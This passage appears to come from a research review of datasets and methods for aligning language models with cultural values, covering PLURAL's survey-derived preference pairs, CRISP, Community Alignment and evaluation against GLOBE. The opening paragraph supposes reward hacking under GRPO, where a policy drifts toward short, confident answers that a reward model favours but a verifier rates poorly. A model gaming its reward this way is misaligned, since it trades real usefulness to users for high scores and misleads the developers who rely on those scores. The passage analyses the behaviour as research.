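Reward hacking is more plausible. During GRPO, a policy can shift towards kinds of answer it almost never wrote before, including one that a reward model scores highly and CultureForest's verifier scores poorly. For example, the answers might have become short and confident, and covered one norm where the verifier checks for three. The verifier classes an answer as satisfying, violating or neutral towards each norm, so comparing those three shares before and after training would show whether the policy had started to give offensive advice or had only become vague. Yuan and colleagues do not establish the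 cause, and until someone does, the fall to 24.0 should not count as a measure of cultural bias in Skywork.

CRISP avoided the fall with all three policies tested. It raised a weaker DeepSeek model's CultureForest score by 11.9 points but left Qwen3-8B's unchanged. Training with CRISP alone lowered answer quality in situations where the original policy had already identified the norm clearly.

### Survey answers as preferences

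PLURAL is based on opinions people gave in interviews for the Integrated Values Survey, not on their judgments of a chatbot's answers. The survey covered 156,658 people in 92 countries. From 20 of those countries, Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents each to match the population by sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world.

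For each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote five requests for advice. Each came with one answer that fitted the respondent's views and one that opposed them, and a second step expanded both into full replies. In one pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents, and the preferred reply advises against it and recommends official channels. The respondent never saw either reply. (The paper gives a total of about 500,000 pairs, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five pairs would make 410,000.)

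The researchers read 50 pairs and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers, though one pair included a scene in a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. A classifier could still identify a respondent's country from the pairs with 78% accuracy, compared with 89% from the survey answers.

They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO for each of five countries. They tested the copies against GLOBE, a separate study that used a survey of middle managers to rate countries from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. A language model rated the copies' answers to 900 dilemmas on the same dimensions. The error is the average distance between a copy's nine ratings and its country's.

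Training reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India, where it fell from 1.30 to 0.94. Training two Qwen models for Brazil reduced it by only 6 to 7%. Using real survey answers helped. With about 5,000 pairs each for India, PLURAL's survey-based pairs reduced the error by 18.1%, while pairs that models wrote around invented Indian characters reduced it by 7.0%.

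However, much of the improvement may not be specific to a country. The trained models were very similar, with only 18% of the variation that GLOBE finds between the countries. The average distance between two models was 0.089, and replacing India's model with another country's can change the error by no more than the distance between them. If India's model is a typical distance from the others, a model trained on another country's respondents would therefore have achieved at least three quarters of India's improvement of 0.36. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that DPO removes the differences, since supervised training on the preferred answers kept up to 30% of the variation.

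### PLURAL against Community Alignment

Agarwal and colleagues trained on Community Alignment's Indian and Brazilian data, limited to prompts that annotators had written themselves. In India, Community Alignment's 53,988 training examples reduced the error less than PLURAL's 18,096. In Brazil, they reported no gain from Community Alignment's 32,648 examples. Community Alignment should in principle be the better source, because it records choices that people made between real answers.

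GLOBE suits PLURAL better than Community Alignment because PLURAL's pairs set two values against each other, as GLOBE's dilemmas do. Someone choosing between Community Alignment's answers may have just liked the clearer one. PLURAL's lead on GLOBE does not show that Indians would find the PLURAL model more useful for ordinary requests.

Human evaluators saw a smaller difference. The study asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values.

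| Comparison | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLURAL chosen over the original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| PLURAL chosen over Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – | 57% |

Neither Brazilian result is distinguishable from chance, nor is the overall result against Community Alignment. The researchers also used only the 36 prompts on which automatic scores differed most, so the models' answers to everyday prompts would probably differ less.

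People's own preferences can also differ from what they consider typical of their country. One Japanese evaluator described the country's values as harmony and unity but personally cared more about individual expression. The survey included a question about personal preference, but the paper analyses only the answers about typical values. A model could do well on this measure by giving every Japanese user the conventional answer, including the many who would not choose it.

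Agarwal and colleagues recognise the risk of stereotyping and point out that faithful data will contain views that many developers would refuse to train on. For example, where a respondent thought men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains advice defending that position. PLURAL also keeps records of individual respondents, so a developer could train for the range of opinion in a country instead of the average, though the experiments did not try this.

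### Cost and the missing comparison

Collecting as many native judgements as CARE did need not be expensive. If an annotator took a minute per answer, rating 31,700 answers would take about 530 hours and cost roughly $9,500 at $18 an hour. This excludes the cost of writing questions, training annotators and checking their work, but it is far below the $500,000 that a smaller vendor contract costs. Finding suitable annotators may be harder than funding the work, particularly for a language such as Santali.

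PLURAL's method needs no new annotators and could cover all 92 countries in the survey, while CRISP's method needs only a list of norms. Both are limited to what their sources contain, and both use language models to apply a norm or a survey answer to a real situation. If those models' output stereotypes Zimbabwe, the stereotype can enter the scenarios, the preferred answers and the final grades without any Zimbabwean having a chance to correct it.

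None of these six studies compares native preferences with transferred English ones while keeping both dataset size and subject matter the same. The Chinese experiment in *CARE* comes closest, with 1,513 native pairs and about 1,700 translated ones, but both the questions and the judges differ. Wu and colleagues compared similar numbers of native ratings in five languages, but only for summaries.

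A direct test would be affordable. Indonesian and American annotators could judge the same 1,500 pairs of answers, each in their own language, on subjects such as grief, money and quarrels with parents. Researchers would train one reward model on each group's judgements, use each model to align a separate copy of the same policy, and ask other Indonesians which copy's answers they preferred.
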